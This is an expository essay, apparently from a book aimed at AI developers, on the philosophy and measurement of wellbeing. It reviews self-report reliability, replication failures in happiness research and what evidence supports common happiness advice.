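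Comparing rival accounts is harder still. The woman with the job offer thinks both money and friends are good for her. But a hedonist thinks friendship is worth nothing beyond the pleasure it brings, so a hedonist wouldn't give up even a little pleasure for friendship itself. The weights might stand for the developer's confidence in each account, so that 0.5 means a 50% chance that hedonism is true. But the developer would still have to decide how much is at stake if hedonism is true compared with if it is false.

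A weighted sum may also be the wrong formula. Fletcher leaves open whether his six goods count equally, and whether any of them is necessary for a good life. If friendship is necessary, no amount of pleasure can make up for a lack of it.

The AI Safety Book describes a model trained on people's ratings of how good or pleasant written scenarios were. It gave −4.6 to diverting a runaway train so that it hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving the train on course. Such a scale may be useful for ranking disasters. But a hedonist and a list theorist would rate the widower's comforting lie differently, and averaging their ratings wouldn't show which was right.

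### How much happiness people want

A developer might hope to get the weights from the public. A heavy weight on happiness would be easier to defend if people everywhere wanted as much of it as possible.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Of these people, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only around 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but didn't wish to be happier.

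Krys and colleagues combined their survey with an older one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and compared each country's ideal with how WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) it was. Happier countries also tend to have higher ideals, so they adjusted for how satisfied people actually were and found a correlation of 0.51. For example, Latin America and Northwestern Europe both report high satisfaction, but Latin Americans set a clearly lower ideal.

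Response habits probably don't explain the pattern. People in poorer countries tend to pick the ends of a scale more often, which should have raised their ideal ratings. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The researchers took a standard life satisfaction questionnaire and asked how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with each statement. Someone might think a perfect person would be too modest or too ambitious to feel fully satisfied, and still want to be as happy as possible themselves. Bradford adds that the data don't show what, if anything, people outside WEIRD countries value more than happiness.

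The results count against instructing a model to maximize every user's satisfaction. They don't refute hedonism, because a hedonist can say that people who would settle for moderate happiness are mistaken about their own good. Krys and colleagues also warn that these differences between countries may not hold between individuals, so a developer can't use them to set one weight for users in Mexico and another for users in Norway.

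### Ways to act without an agreed account

Developers have to release a model even if they can't settle which account of wellbeing is right, and they can use several rules to choose a policy when the accounts disagree.

Weighted averaging is attractive mainly because it always gives an answer, but the developer has to invent both the weights and the common scale. Averaging also permits the same bad trades as Ruan and colleagues' flourishing score, so A can win with 3 out of 10 for objective goods.

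Dominance, the rule that eliminated B, only requires ranking the policies by each account's own standard, so nobody has to decide how much pleasure a friendship is worth. But the rule can't choose between A and C, and in practice one policy is seldom better than another by every standard.

The developer could also limit the worst case. One way is to pick the policy whose lowest score is highest. That would be C, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 5 for B and 3 for A. This still treats a 3 for objective goods as worse than a 5 for pleasure, so it needs a common scale. Setting a separate minimum for each account, as Ruan and colleagues do for each important dimension, avoids the need for one. For example, a minimum of 4 for objective goods would rule out A. The AI Safety Book describes a similar method for a single wellbeing score, in which a second model penalises any action that it predicts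 will leave people below a threshold.

Minimum scores work well for ruling out disastrous policies, but someone has to choose the minimum, and lowering it from 4 to 3 would make A acceptable again. The most demanding account alone can also rule out a policy. With a minimum of 4, a policy that users loved and freely chose would fail if a list theorist gave it 3.9.

The developer could instead describe A and C to users and let them choose. Laukkonen and colleagues favour this kind of choice, and a list theorist can agree with them, especially if she puts autonomy on her list. But the AI Safety Book notes that if autonomy and happiness can overrule every other good, it is unclear whether the list really contains anything else.

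If the choice is left to users, they may choose as the monk did, without knowing what the alternative is like. A short trial of each policy would help, though in a week of C they might feel the effort of ringing old friends and none of the benefit.

The developer can reasonably start with the rules that require the fewest assumptions: drop dominated policies such as B, set minimum scores low enough that few people would dispute them, and offer users the remaining policies. But the developer still has to set a default, and if both A and C remain, choosing between them means deciding how much an enjoyable evening is worth compared with a friend.

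## Whether self-reports measure how well a life is going

A developer that has chosen an account of wellbeing still has to find out how its users are doing, and in practice it will mostly ask them. Much of the best-known evidence against such self-reports has held up poorly in larger studies. For decades, that evidence had suggested that the answers were nearly worthless, because rain or the previous question on the form could change them. Self-reports have other problems, though, and some are worse when the person answering has just been talking to the AI under test.

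### The weather study and the question-order studies

In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested whether people judge their whole lives by their current mood. They had 61 undergraduates sit in a small, dark, soundproofed room and describe a happy or sad event in detail. They told some of the students that the room made people tense and depressed. Students who wrote about a sad event reported less satisfaction with their lives, unless they could blame the room for how they felt.

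For the second experiment, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and the rainy ones came several days into a new spell of rain (Schwarz and Clore, 2003, *Mood as Information*). People rated their lives lower in the rain, but the gap disappeared if the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current mood as information about their lives until something reminds them that it has another cause.

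Schwarz and Strack (1999) describe a similar problem with question order in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*. In one study, students said how often they went on dates and how satisfied they were with life. Their answers were almost unrelated when the life question came first (a correlation of −0.12), but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Asking about marriage before life in general raised the correlation between those two answers from 0.32 to 0.67. But when researchers introduced the two questions as a pair, it was only 0.18, presumably because people took the general question to be about the rest of their lives.

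Schwarz and Strack also report that people rated their lives more highly after finding a dime on a photocopier, sitting in a pleasant room or watching the German football team win a championship match. The two psychologists thought answers about life as a whole were "too context-dependent to provide reliable information" about a population. If they were right, a developer who surveyed its users would learn more about their circumstances when they answered than about how well their lives were going.

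### What happened in larger samples

The early experiments were small. The weather study had 84 people across six combinations of weather and interviewer's script, or about 14 in each. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reports that studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per group, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

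The effects they reported were very large. In the weather study the gap was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) compares this with a gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. Lucas adds that if rain affects satisfaction through mood, its effect on satisfaction should be smaller than its effect on mood. For example, if rain lowers mood by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood shifts reported satisfaction by half of one, then rain should lower reported satisfaction by a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet the published effects on satisfaction were often at least as large as the effects of the same treatments on mood.

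Lucas and Lawless looked for the weather effect in the answers of almost a million Americans and found no sign that weather systematically influenced life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian survey and found an effect of roughly zero. Yap and colleagues ran nine new experiments on mood, with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and the average was about 0.15 of a standard deviation, less than a tenth of the original average. That would be about a quarter of a point on the scale used in the weather study.

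Simonsohn argues that the gap in the original study came from unusually low ratings on the rainy days, which followed other rainy days, and not from unusually high ratings on the sunny ones. This answers the objection that an ordinary sunny day in Australia is nothing like the first sunny day after an Illinois winter. Lucas and Lawless also checked days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season and found no larger effect. Schwarz makes the better objection that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and the large surveys didn't measure mood. The theory may therefore still be right, but his objection doesn't show that rain seriously distorts survey answers.

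Some researchers do find weather effects. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad's *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* reports an effect in two large Canadian health surveys, stronger among women and people in poor health. In a study described in PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?*, life satisfaction depended more on that day's sunshine among farmers, builders and others who worked outdoors. But a wet day may really be worse for a builder, so part of that effect may not be measurement error.

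Schimmack and Oishi also failed to reproduce the large differences reported for question order, and when they pooled the available studies, most showed small ones. They think this is because people already have their health and relationships in mind when they judge their lives, so a reminder adds little, and topics such as the local buses don't seem relevant. The exception is a large Gallup survey analysed by the economist Angus Deaton, in which people rated their lives moderately lower after questions about politics. The drop disappeared when the interviewer asked about the person's own life in between.

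The failed replications make self-reports look better because they remove a reason to distrust them, the original claim that trivial things distort people's answers. But when researchers fail to reproduce a finding about what makes people happy, a developer loses a reason to give advice based on it. Lucas took part in several of the self-report replications and has defended self-reports for years, but a separate team produced the Australian result.

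Still, a question can survive rain and give the wrong answer for other reasons.

### How repeatable the answers are

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If y is a person's answer, y* the answer they would give without error, and e the error, then

y = y* + e, and reliability = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e))

Researchers usually estimate reliability by asking the same people the same questions twice. If what the questions measure hasn't changed in between, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the answers equals the reliability. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) questioned 229 employed women in Texas twice, two weeks apart. They measured affect with a diary in which each woman divided the previous day into episodes and rated her feelings in each. They then subtracted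 her negative feelings from her positive ones, giving longer episodes more weight. The table also includes results from other studies that Lucas or Krueger and Schkade describe.

| Measure | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, one question | One hour | 0.62 |
| Life satisfaction, one question | Two weeks | 0.59 |
| Affect, from a diary of one day | Two weeks | 0.64 |
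| Satisfaction with Life Scale, five questions | One month | 0.84 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale, five questions | Two months | 0.64 and 0.82, in two studies |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale, five questions | Four years | 0.54 |
| Household income | Two weeks | 0.96 |

People's answers match their earlier ones about as closely after two weeks as after an hour, which suggests that the differences come mostly from noise in each answer rather than changes in their lives. Lucas and Donnellan used surveys that followed the same people for years and estimated the reliability of a single question to be somewhat higher, between 0.67 and 0.75. Asking several questions helps because random errors partly cancel. If one question has a reliability of 0.6, five equally reliable questions with unrelated errors would have a combined reliability of about 0.88.

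These figures are good enough for comparing large groups but poor for judging one person. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.6. The random error in one answer then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the error in the change between a user's two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If a user moves from 6 to 7 after a month with a new model, the developer has learned almost nothing about her. But with 10,000 users on each of two versions, chance would rarely produce a difference in averages of more than 0.06. The same survey could therefore be useful for deciding which version to release and still be a very noisy reward for a particular conversation.

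Noise in self-reports also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If loneliness and life satisfaction truly correlate at −0.5, and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, a researcher will observe a correlation of about −0.3. A weak association in a survey of AI users may therefore be partly due to unreliable questions.

High reliability doesn't show that a question measures how well someone's life is going. Users asked for their shoe size every month would also give extremely consistent answers. Krueger and Schkade also warn that persistent errors inflate the correlation between repeated answers. Someone who always rounds up because complaining seems rude will give the same 8 in March and April, and the calculation will treat that error as part of her true score.

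### Whether the answers are about wellbeing

Researchers need outside evidence to show that a measure is valid. People who report low life satisfaction are more likely to die by suicide or attempt it, and people dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit. Reports by friends and relatives correlate with people's own reports at about 0.42 on average. This agreement is moderate, and friends' reports are imperfect too, since friends may hear only about the good parts of someone's life. But the correlation would be hard to explain if people answered at random or according to the weather.

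This evidence supports the modest conclusion that people's answers reflect how they think their lives are going. In *How to Measure Happinesses*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack treats that as the purpose of the question, since each person compares her life with her own idea of a good one and researchers don't have to define one for her. He adds that the answers are far from perfectly valid even for this purpose. The answers also can't settle disputes between accounts of wellbeing. Even if Nozick's deceived woman truthfully answered 9, hedonists and their critics would still disagree about how well her life was going.

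### What a number on a scale means

Suppose a developer asks two groups of users whether they are not too happy (1), pretty happy (2) or very happy (3). Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, half answer 1 and half answer 3. Both groups average 2, so they tie.

But nobody has shown that the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". If the second step is twice as big, the three answers should score 1, 2 and 4. Group A still averages 2, but group B now averages 2.5 and is happier. If the first step is bigger, the scores might be 1, 3 and 4. Then A averages 3 and B averages 2.5, so A is happier, even though the users' answers haven't changed.

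A little algebra shows when this can happen. Call the three scores s₁, s₂ and s₃. A group's average is

s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (share answering 2 or 3) + (s₃ − s₂) × (share answering 3)

Both steps are positive, whatever their size. So one group has a higher average than another under every scoring that keeps the answers in order if it has at least as large a share of people at or above every point on the scale, and a larger share at or above at least one point. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a group with 80% answering 2 or 3 and 40% answering 3 has a higher average than a group where those shares are 70% and 30%, however the numbers are spaced. Groups A and B don't meet this condition because A has more people at 2 or above and B has more people at 3.

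An AI could easily produce a crossing like this. A franker model might help some unhappy users out of a bad situation and annoy contented ones, while a flattering model does neither. A developer who looks only at the averages won't see that the models' ranking depends on how the scale's points are spaced. Comparing the share of users who answer 3 or below on a scale from 0 to 10 avoids this problem, because the spacing doesn't affect that share. That share may also be the better statistic for an alarm.

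The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that even when one group's answers are higher than another's throughout the distribution, that group may not be happier on average. People who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. "Very happy" covers everyone from the mildly cheerful to the ecstatic, and nothing in the data rules out that the ecstatic are all in the group with the lower answers.

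Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and estimating the curve's average μ and spread σ from the answers. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two groups can then still be reversed unless their spreads are exactly equal. If one group has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 1.2, the first seems happier. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^h keeps everyone in the same order of happiness. But the average of e^h over a bell curve is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 2.72 for the first group and 2.77 for the second, so the second now seems happier. When the group with the higher average also has the larger spread, a similar formula that stretches the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking. Bond and Lang were able to reverse the standard result in each of the nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined.

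One reply is that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. In the example, the step from h = 1 to h = 2 counts for more than seven times as much as the step from −1 to 0. It would be odd, though possible, for people to use a happiness scale that way, and the further apart two groups are, the odder the scale has to be to reverse their order. Another reply is to compare the typical person in each group, because stretching the scale can't change which of two medians is higher. That works if the developer cares about the typical user, but it overlooks the harm if a new model makes a tenth of users miserable.

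Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald's *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) compared people's reported feelings with their later behaviour, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people over time in Germany, Britain and Australia. The less satisfied people said they were with their partner, job or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was roughly linear, so a one-point difference in satisfaction went with a similar difference in the chance of leaving anywhere on the scale. A single number for feelings also predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

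This makes it hard to believe the numbers are arbitrary. It doesn't prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving a husband may not rise evenly with misery. If it rises slowly at first and then steeply, and people also use the scale unevenly, the two effects could cancel out and produce a straight line. But a critic who wants to reverse a ranking by stretching the top of the scale now has to explain why the stretch doesn't show up in people's behaviour. It seems reasonable for a developer to use ordinary averages when a difference persists under moderate changes in spacing, and to distrust the difference when a small change reverses it.

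### When people start using the scale differently

All of this assumes that people keep using the scale the same way. A woman who joins a running club may lower her answer to "How fit are you?" from 8 to 6 while getting faster every week, because she now compares herself with runners. Schwarz and Strack mention a similar explanation for why women's satisfaction at work hadn't risen with their conditions, which is that the improvement led women to compare themselves with men, who were still doing better.

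An AI can raise or lower a user's standards. A good tutor might show a student how much there is to learn, leaving her more capable but less satisfied. An AI companion that constantly tells a man how well he is coping might lower his standard for a good week, so that he rates his life more highly.

Researchers can check whether users have changed how they use the rating scale by having them rate a short description of an invented person as well as themselves. Suppose users give the invented person a 6 before a month of using the AI and a 6.5 afterwards. The description hasn't changed, so if their own ratings also rose by half a point, the whole rise could be a change in how they use the scale. The check fails if users apply one standard to the invented person and another to themselves.

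Repeating a survey can also change the answers. Shrout and colleagues found in 2018 that people report more anxiety and physical symptoms the first time they are asked than they do later. A company that surveyed users before and after a month with its assistant would probably see reported anxiety fall even if the assistant had no effect. A comparison group that answered equally often without using the assistant would reveal this, because its reported anxiety should fall as well.

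People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Alvarez and Marquez-Padilla (2018) found that ratings of life satisfaction were related to the pass mark in a country's schools, while answers to questions without numbers, such as whether people had felt depressed, were not. Where 75% is the lowest passing mark, people may see a life satisfaction rating of 7 as a poor score. A company with users in many countries should compare versions of a model within each country before it pools the results.

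### The ladder picture and the limits of memory

Small changes in a question's wording can alter what people think about when they answer. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by where people place themselves on an imagined ladder, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. Bradford describes research from 2024 suggesting that the ladder makes people think of hierarchy. When researchers left the ladder out of the question, people focused less on power and wealth and more on health, relationships and family.

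A user who has taken a lower-paid job to be near her children might therefore place herself on a middle rung and still report high satisfaction. A model trained on ladder ratings could favour advice about promotions just because the survey used a picture of a ladder. But this effect shouldn't be a reason to reject every measure that rises with income. Schimmack points out that money buys food, shelter and medicine, so anyone who calls the link with income a bias has to show that it is one.

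Questions about feelings have a different weakness, because people have to answer them from memory. In an experiment published in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute in one trial, and in another for a minute followed by 30 seconds in slightly less cold water. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain. People tend to judge a past experience by its worst or best moment and its ending, and to neglect how long it lasted. Their memories of a feeling can also change over time. Breckler asked blood donors how they had felt while giving blood, and the longer he waited to ask, the more anxiety they remembered.

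If people remember conversations with an AI in the same way, they may rate a tedious hour that ends with a compliment above a useful one that ends with an awkward question. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people on their phones several times a day how they feel, or by using a diary like Krueger and Schkade's. But Lucas reports that answers to life satisfaction questions agree with friends' reports, and with other things that ought to go with wellbeing, at least as well as diary measures do. Frequent questions may also create new errors. Baird and Lucas found that people who rated their personality in several situations exaggerated how much it differed between situations, compared with people who rated it in only one. A user who has to rate her mood after every chat might likewise start to look for differences between chats.

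### Reports to an AI, and reports about one

In almost all of this research, people told a researcher about their lives, in which the researcher had no part. AI companies often collect their data in the chat window, from users who have just been talking to the product.

People adjust their answers to their audience. Schwarz and Strack report that people claim higher wellbeing in a personal interview than on a private form. The difference was larger when the interviewer was of the opposite sex and disappeared when the interviewer was severely disabled, apparently because people didn't like to boast to someone worse off. These experiments come from the same period as the weather study, so their details deserve some caution, though a pooled analysis of surveys also found higher wellbeing in face-to-face interviews than in postal ones. It is harder to predict how people will answer a chatbot.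 Someone who thinks of it as software may be franker than with a human interviewer, but a user who thinks of it as a friend may not want to tell it that she has been lonelier since she started using it, even though that is the answer the company most needs.

The conversation before a survey can also affect the answers, as an earlier question can. Large studies found that a single question about dating has little effect on what people say about their lives, but none of them tested the effect of an hour-long conversation about a divorce. Deaton's result with the political questions suggests that a change of subject can matter and that a neutral question in between can help. A developer could also wait a day and send the survey by email, preferably from someone other than the AI.

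To answer questions about the AI itself, like the MIT Media Lab's, users have to guess how their lives would have gone without it. They may also feel loyal to it or want to justify the subscription. It is safer for the company to randomly assign users to different versions of the AI, ask them how their lives are going without mentioning AI, and compare the answers.

Random assignment keeps the difference between two versions of a model correct when an error is the same for both groups, such as everybody adding half a point out of politeness, but it doesn't remove an error that one version causes. Suppose a warm model leads users to round their answers up by 0.3 and a brisk one doesn't, while both groups' lives go equally well. The warm model would score 0.3 higher, and surveying another million users would only make the company more confident in the wrong result. Friends' reports or records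 of what users did could expose the error, but if the company trains on the answers first, the model may learn to increase the error.

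## Which findings about happiness have held up

A good survey can measure how users are doing, but to decide what a model should advise, a developer also needs research on what makes people happier. The best-supported findings are mostly about what makes people unhappy. Many popular tips for becoming happier rest on experiments too small to show whether they work, and one very precise published figure turned out to be meaningless.

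### The critical positivity ratio

In 2005, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and her co-author Marcial Losada reported that people flourish if their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1, up to a limit of 11.6346 to 1. They applied the lower threshold to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Other researchers cited the paper more than 300 times, and the paperback of Fredrickson's book *Positivity* advertised a "3-to-1 ratio that will change your life".

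Losada derived the thresholds from the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how a heated fluid circulates. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) showed that he had given no reason to think emotions follow these equations. The thresholds also depend on constants he chose arbitrarily, and different values would have produced different thresholds.

Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the model that year. Fredrickson accepted that the mathematics was questionable but maintained that a tipping point might still exist. Her data couldn't have revealed one. She and Losada had divided students into flourishing and non-flourishing groups, whose average ratios in one sample were 3.2 and 2.3. Those averages fall on either side of 2.9, but they could easily do so even if flourishing rose steadily with the ratio.

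In a follow-up, *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014), Brown, Sokal and Friedman used the published statistics to estimate how widely the students' ratios varied. In the group that wasn't flourishing, the standard deviation was about 1.8, which put the supposed threshold only a third of a standard deviation above that group's average. About 36% of the group would have exceeded it, so the original data probably contradicted the claim.

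Unsurprisingly, people who are doing well tend to report a higher ratio of positive to negative emotion. But a user who logs her moods and gets a ratio of 2.5 has no reason to worry that she has missed a target.

### Meaning, pleasure and gene expression

Another of Fredrickson's claims seemed to offer biological evidence about which kind of wellbeing is better. In 2013, she and her colleagues reported that people with more pleasure in their lives had more active inflammation genes and less active antiviral genes, while people with more meaning showed the opposite pattern.

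In *More Questions than Answers*, Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) reanalysed data from 76 people. Fredrickson's team had measured these people's pleasure and meaning with a 14-item questionnaire. Brown and MacDonald's team divided the items into two groups in every possible way, and almost every division produced a "significant" link with gene expression, but random numbers did so nearly as often.

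Removing one man's data also reversed the result. With him included, the unhealthy gene pattern was 3.6% stronger in people with high pleasure scores and 7.3% weaker in people with high meaning scores. Without him, it was 8.8% weaker for pleasure and 5.3% stronger for meaning.

In *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, the original team reported confirming their finding with 122 new participants. They used a new statistical method, and this time only meaning was linked to the genes. But when Brown and colleagues applied the new method to the old sample, they found that only pleasure was linked to them.

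Bateman, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) found the link with meaning again in a study of 143 older adults, *Social genomics, cognition, and well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic*. But in one of their analyses, lonelier people also had the healthier pattern, even though researchers first identified the unhealthy pattern in lonely people. Fredrickson's team hasn't withdrawn its claim, but the evidence for it is too inconsistent to rely on. *The health consequences of politically-induced trauma*, a 2026 paper, nevertheless presents the effect of meaning on gene expression as established.

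Even a solid result wouldn't refute hedonism, since a hedonist could value meaning for sparing people the unpleasantness of illness.

### Income

Studies disagree about the best-known claim on money and happiness, that happiness stops rising with income above $75,000 a year. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported this in 2010, using more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment or sadness during much of the previous day. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

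Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) concludes that the plateau is real but applies only to the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness stops rising at an income of about $100,000. For people in the middle of the distribution, happiness rises steadily with income. Among the happiest people it seems to rise faster above $100,000, though the evidence for this is weaker.

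Kahneman and Deaton overstated the plateau because their questions were too easy to answer positively. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive emotions, so the questions could identify miserable people but couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. A developer who used similar questions could find out whether a model relieved misery, but might miss any effect on users who were already doing well.

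The relationship between income and happiness is also weak. Happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Between $15,000 and $250,000, or about four doublings, median happiness rises by about five points on a 100-point scale. The correlation is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation in happiness between people. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

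All of these studies compare richer people with poorer people, so they don't show what a pay rise would do. Trials that give people money come closer. In a preregistered German trial, people who received €1,200 a month for three years had substantially better mental health and wellbeing, and the gains persisted 18 months after the payments ended. But *How effective is more money*, which reports an American trial, found no improvement in the survey outcomes specified in advance. This surprised both experts and laypeople. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, who ran the trial, think that receiving some money, but not enough, reminded people of needs they still couldn't meet.

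### The midlife low

Many surveys find that people are less happy in middle age than when they are young or old. *The Midlife Crisis* supports this with data on about 500,000 people in rich countries, and checks that the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between generations. Suicide, sleeping problems and alcohol dependence also peak in midlife, so it isn't just a result of how people answer questions about satisfaction.

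However, the pattern is strongest in rich countries and absent in the Middle East and the former communist countries, according to *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory* (Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues, 2021). The paper also lists several possible causes. People may work hardest in middle age and enjoy the proceeds later, they may get better at managing their emotions, or some societies may look after older people well.

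A model can't assure an unhappy 47-year-old that she will feel better at 60. If her unhappiness comes from overwork, she may feel better when she retires, but if it comes from her marriage, telling her to wait may be bad advice.

### Gratitude, company, mindfulness, exercise and nature

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the five happiness strategies that the media recommend most often. They looked for experiments that had enough participants or were preregistered. Preregistering a study means publishing the planned analysis before seeing the data, which prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Folk and Dunn screened thousands of studies and found 57 papers that met their criteria, according to LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?*.

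Small experiments can mislead even when researchers are honest. Suppose writing thank-you letters raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and a researcher compares 20 people who write them with 20 who don't. The difference between the groups must be about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. She has roughly a one in ten chance of finding a difference that large, and if she does, she will report at least three times the true effect. She would need almost 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, most of the effects readers see from experiments this small will be exaggerated.

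Dunn told Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* that about 95% of the experiments on meditation, exercise and nature were too small to trust by current standards. The better ones gave these results:

| Strategy | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | People feel better soon after writing messages of thanks | The effect is small and may be brief |
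| Company | Talking to strangers and acting more outgoing both improve mood | There are few good studies |
| Mindfulness | Six of eight large experiments found that stress-reduction courses made people happier | The courses also provide company, and the one preregistered study found no benefit |
| Exercise | Some of 12 large experiments found better mood after a single session | Five found this only in comparison with dull activities, such as watching a documentary on bookbinding |
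| Nature | Four large experiments found some benefit | Participants' or researchers' expectations may explain it |

Folk and Dunn then reviewed preregistered experiments on any strategy for raising happiness and found 48 papers. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* reports that gratitude did fairly well. In one experiment with more than 900 undergraduates, those who expressed gratitude in letters, texts or posts were happier and more satisfied with their lives the next day than those who listed their activities. Spending money on other people also held up, but performing acts of kindness for four weeks made no difference to wellbeing. Dunn compares the typical benefit to a diet on which people lose about four pounds.

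The evidence for sending someone a message of thanks is stronger than the evidence for keeping a private gratitude journal. Pooled estimates of the effect of gratitude exercises on wellbeing range from 0.14 to 0.46 of a standard deviation, but flaws in the underlying studies carry over into these estimates. *The effects of gratitude interventions* reviewed 64 studies and rated most of them at high risk of bias. Keeping a gratitude journal has some value, but the hypothetical rubric that makes it "essential" would still be a mistake.

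Some scientists think Folk and Dunn are too strict. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that preregistration doesn't make a bad study good, and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. Combining studies reduces random error, but it can't recover unpublished results. Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation, objects that the second review ignored hundreds of studies, and says it is obvious that meditation training reduces symptoms of anxiety and depression. Both sides could be right, because Folk and Dunn left out research on people with diagnosed mental health problems, and meditation might help anxious people while doing little for those who are already well.

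The absence of good evidence is also different from evidence that something fails. Folk and Dunn found no preregistered study of exercise, but Dunn says that anyone who enjoys a three-mile run every morning should carry on.

### Unemployment, bereavement and depression

Killingsworth and colleagues suggest the unhappiness that persists above an income of $100,000 comes from troubles like heartbreak, bereavement and depression, which money can't fix. Researchers have much firmer evidence about these troubles than about gratitude.

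Richard Lucas and colleagues found that people who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and, on average, only partly recovered, even after they found new work. They were testing the view, then held by many psychologists, that people return to their usual level of happiness after almost anything. Their data came from a survey that followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. Because the survey questioned the same people before and after they lost their jobs, the drop is hard to explain by unhappy people being more likely to be unemployed.

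Bereavement also seems to lower people's ratings substantially. The recently widowed score 1.5 points below the newly married, though part of that gap comes from the newlyweds' happiness. People do recover from many losses, but Fabian and colleagues think changes in how people use rating scales may have made the recovery look more complete than it is.

Depression is among the clearest cases. In a large American survey, people who had ever been diagnosed with depression scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than those who hadn't. Treatment also helps. In *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* (2024), the journal version of their 2021 paper, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues describe the effects of common treatments as arguably underwhelming but accept that experiments have shown they work. Modest effects are worth far more in treating a serious illness than in improving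 an ordinary day.

### Why a sound correlation may give bad advice

Fabian and colleagues argue that researchers have focused on listing the "drivers" of wellbeing and estimating how large their effects are, without explaining how each one works. They are writing for governments, but a model that gives advice has the same problem.

One difficulty is confounding, in which a third factor explains the link between two others. Married people are more satisfied with their lives on average, but people in poor marriages are much less satisfied than single people, and those who regard their spouse as a friend are the most satisfied. If friendship explains the link, a model's claim that marriage makes people happier may persuade an unhappy wife to stay in a marriage that doesn't make her happier.

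An experiment solves confounding but may not show which part of a treatment worked. Some doctors send lonely or stressed patients to exercise classes. The exercise may help by lowering stress hormones, or the patients may benefit from meeting people. If most of the benefit comes from meeting people, users will miss it when an AI model designs a workout for them to do alone at home.

Effects also vary between people. In one analysis, having a degree was associated with higher life satisfaction among the least satisfied people, but the association weakened at higher levels of satisfaction and turned negative near the top. *Costs and Benefits of Acting Extraverted* describes a trial in which 147 people spent a week either acting outgoing or following a comparison instruction. Acting outgoing improved mood overall, but introverts benefited less. An average gain can also hide harm to some people.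 If some advice raises wellbeing by 0.3 points for 70% of users and lowers it by 0.4 for the rest, the average gain is 0.09, and a developer who looks only at the average will recommend advice that harms 30% of users.

Finally, a relationship can change once people act on it, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Fabian and colleagues give the example of call-centre workers, who sell more on days when the weather puts them in a good mood. A happiness programme might not raise sales in the same way, because workers who see it as a trick to get more out of them may deliberately slow down. In another case, compulsory training in positive attitudes left long-term unemployed people more demoralised and cynical.

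AI advice could have this effect on a very large scale. A thank-you letter may please people partly because it shows that someone took the time to think about them. If millions of people send letters that an AI suggested and drafted, recipients may stop taking them as a sign of affection, and senders may get less out of them. Experiments done before AI could write these letters can't rule this out.

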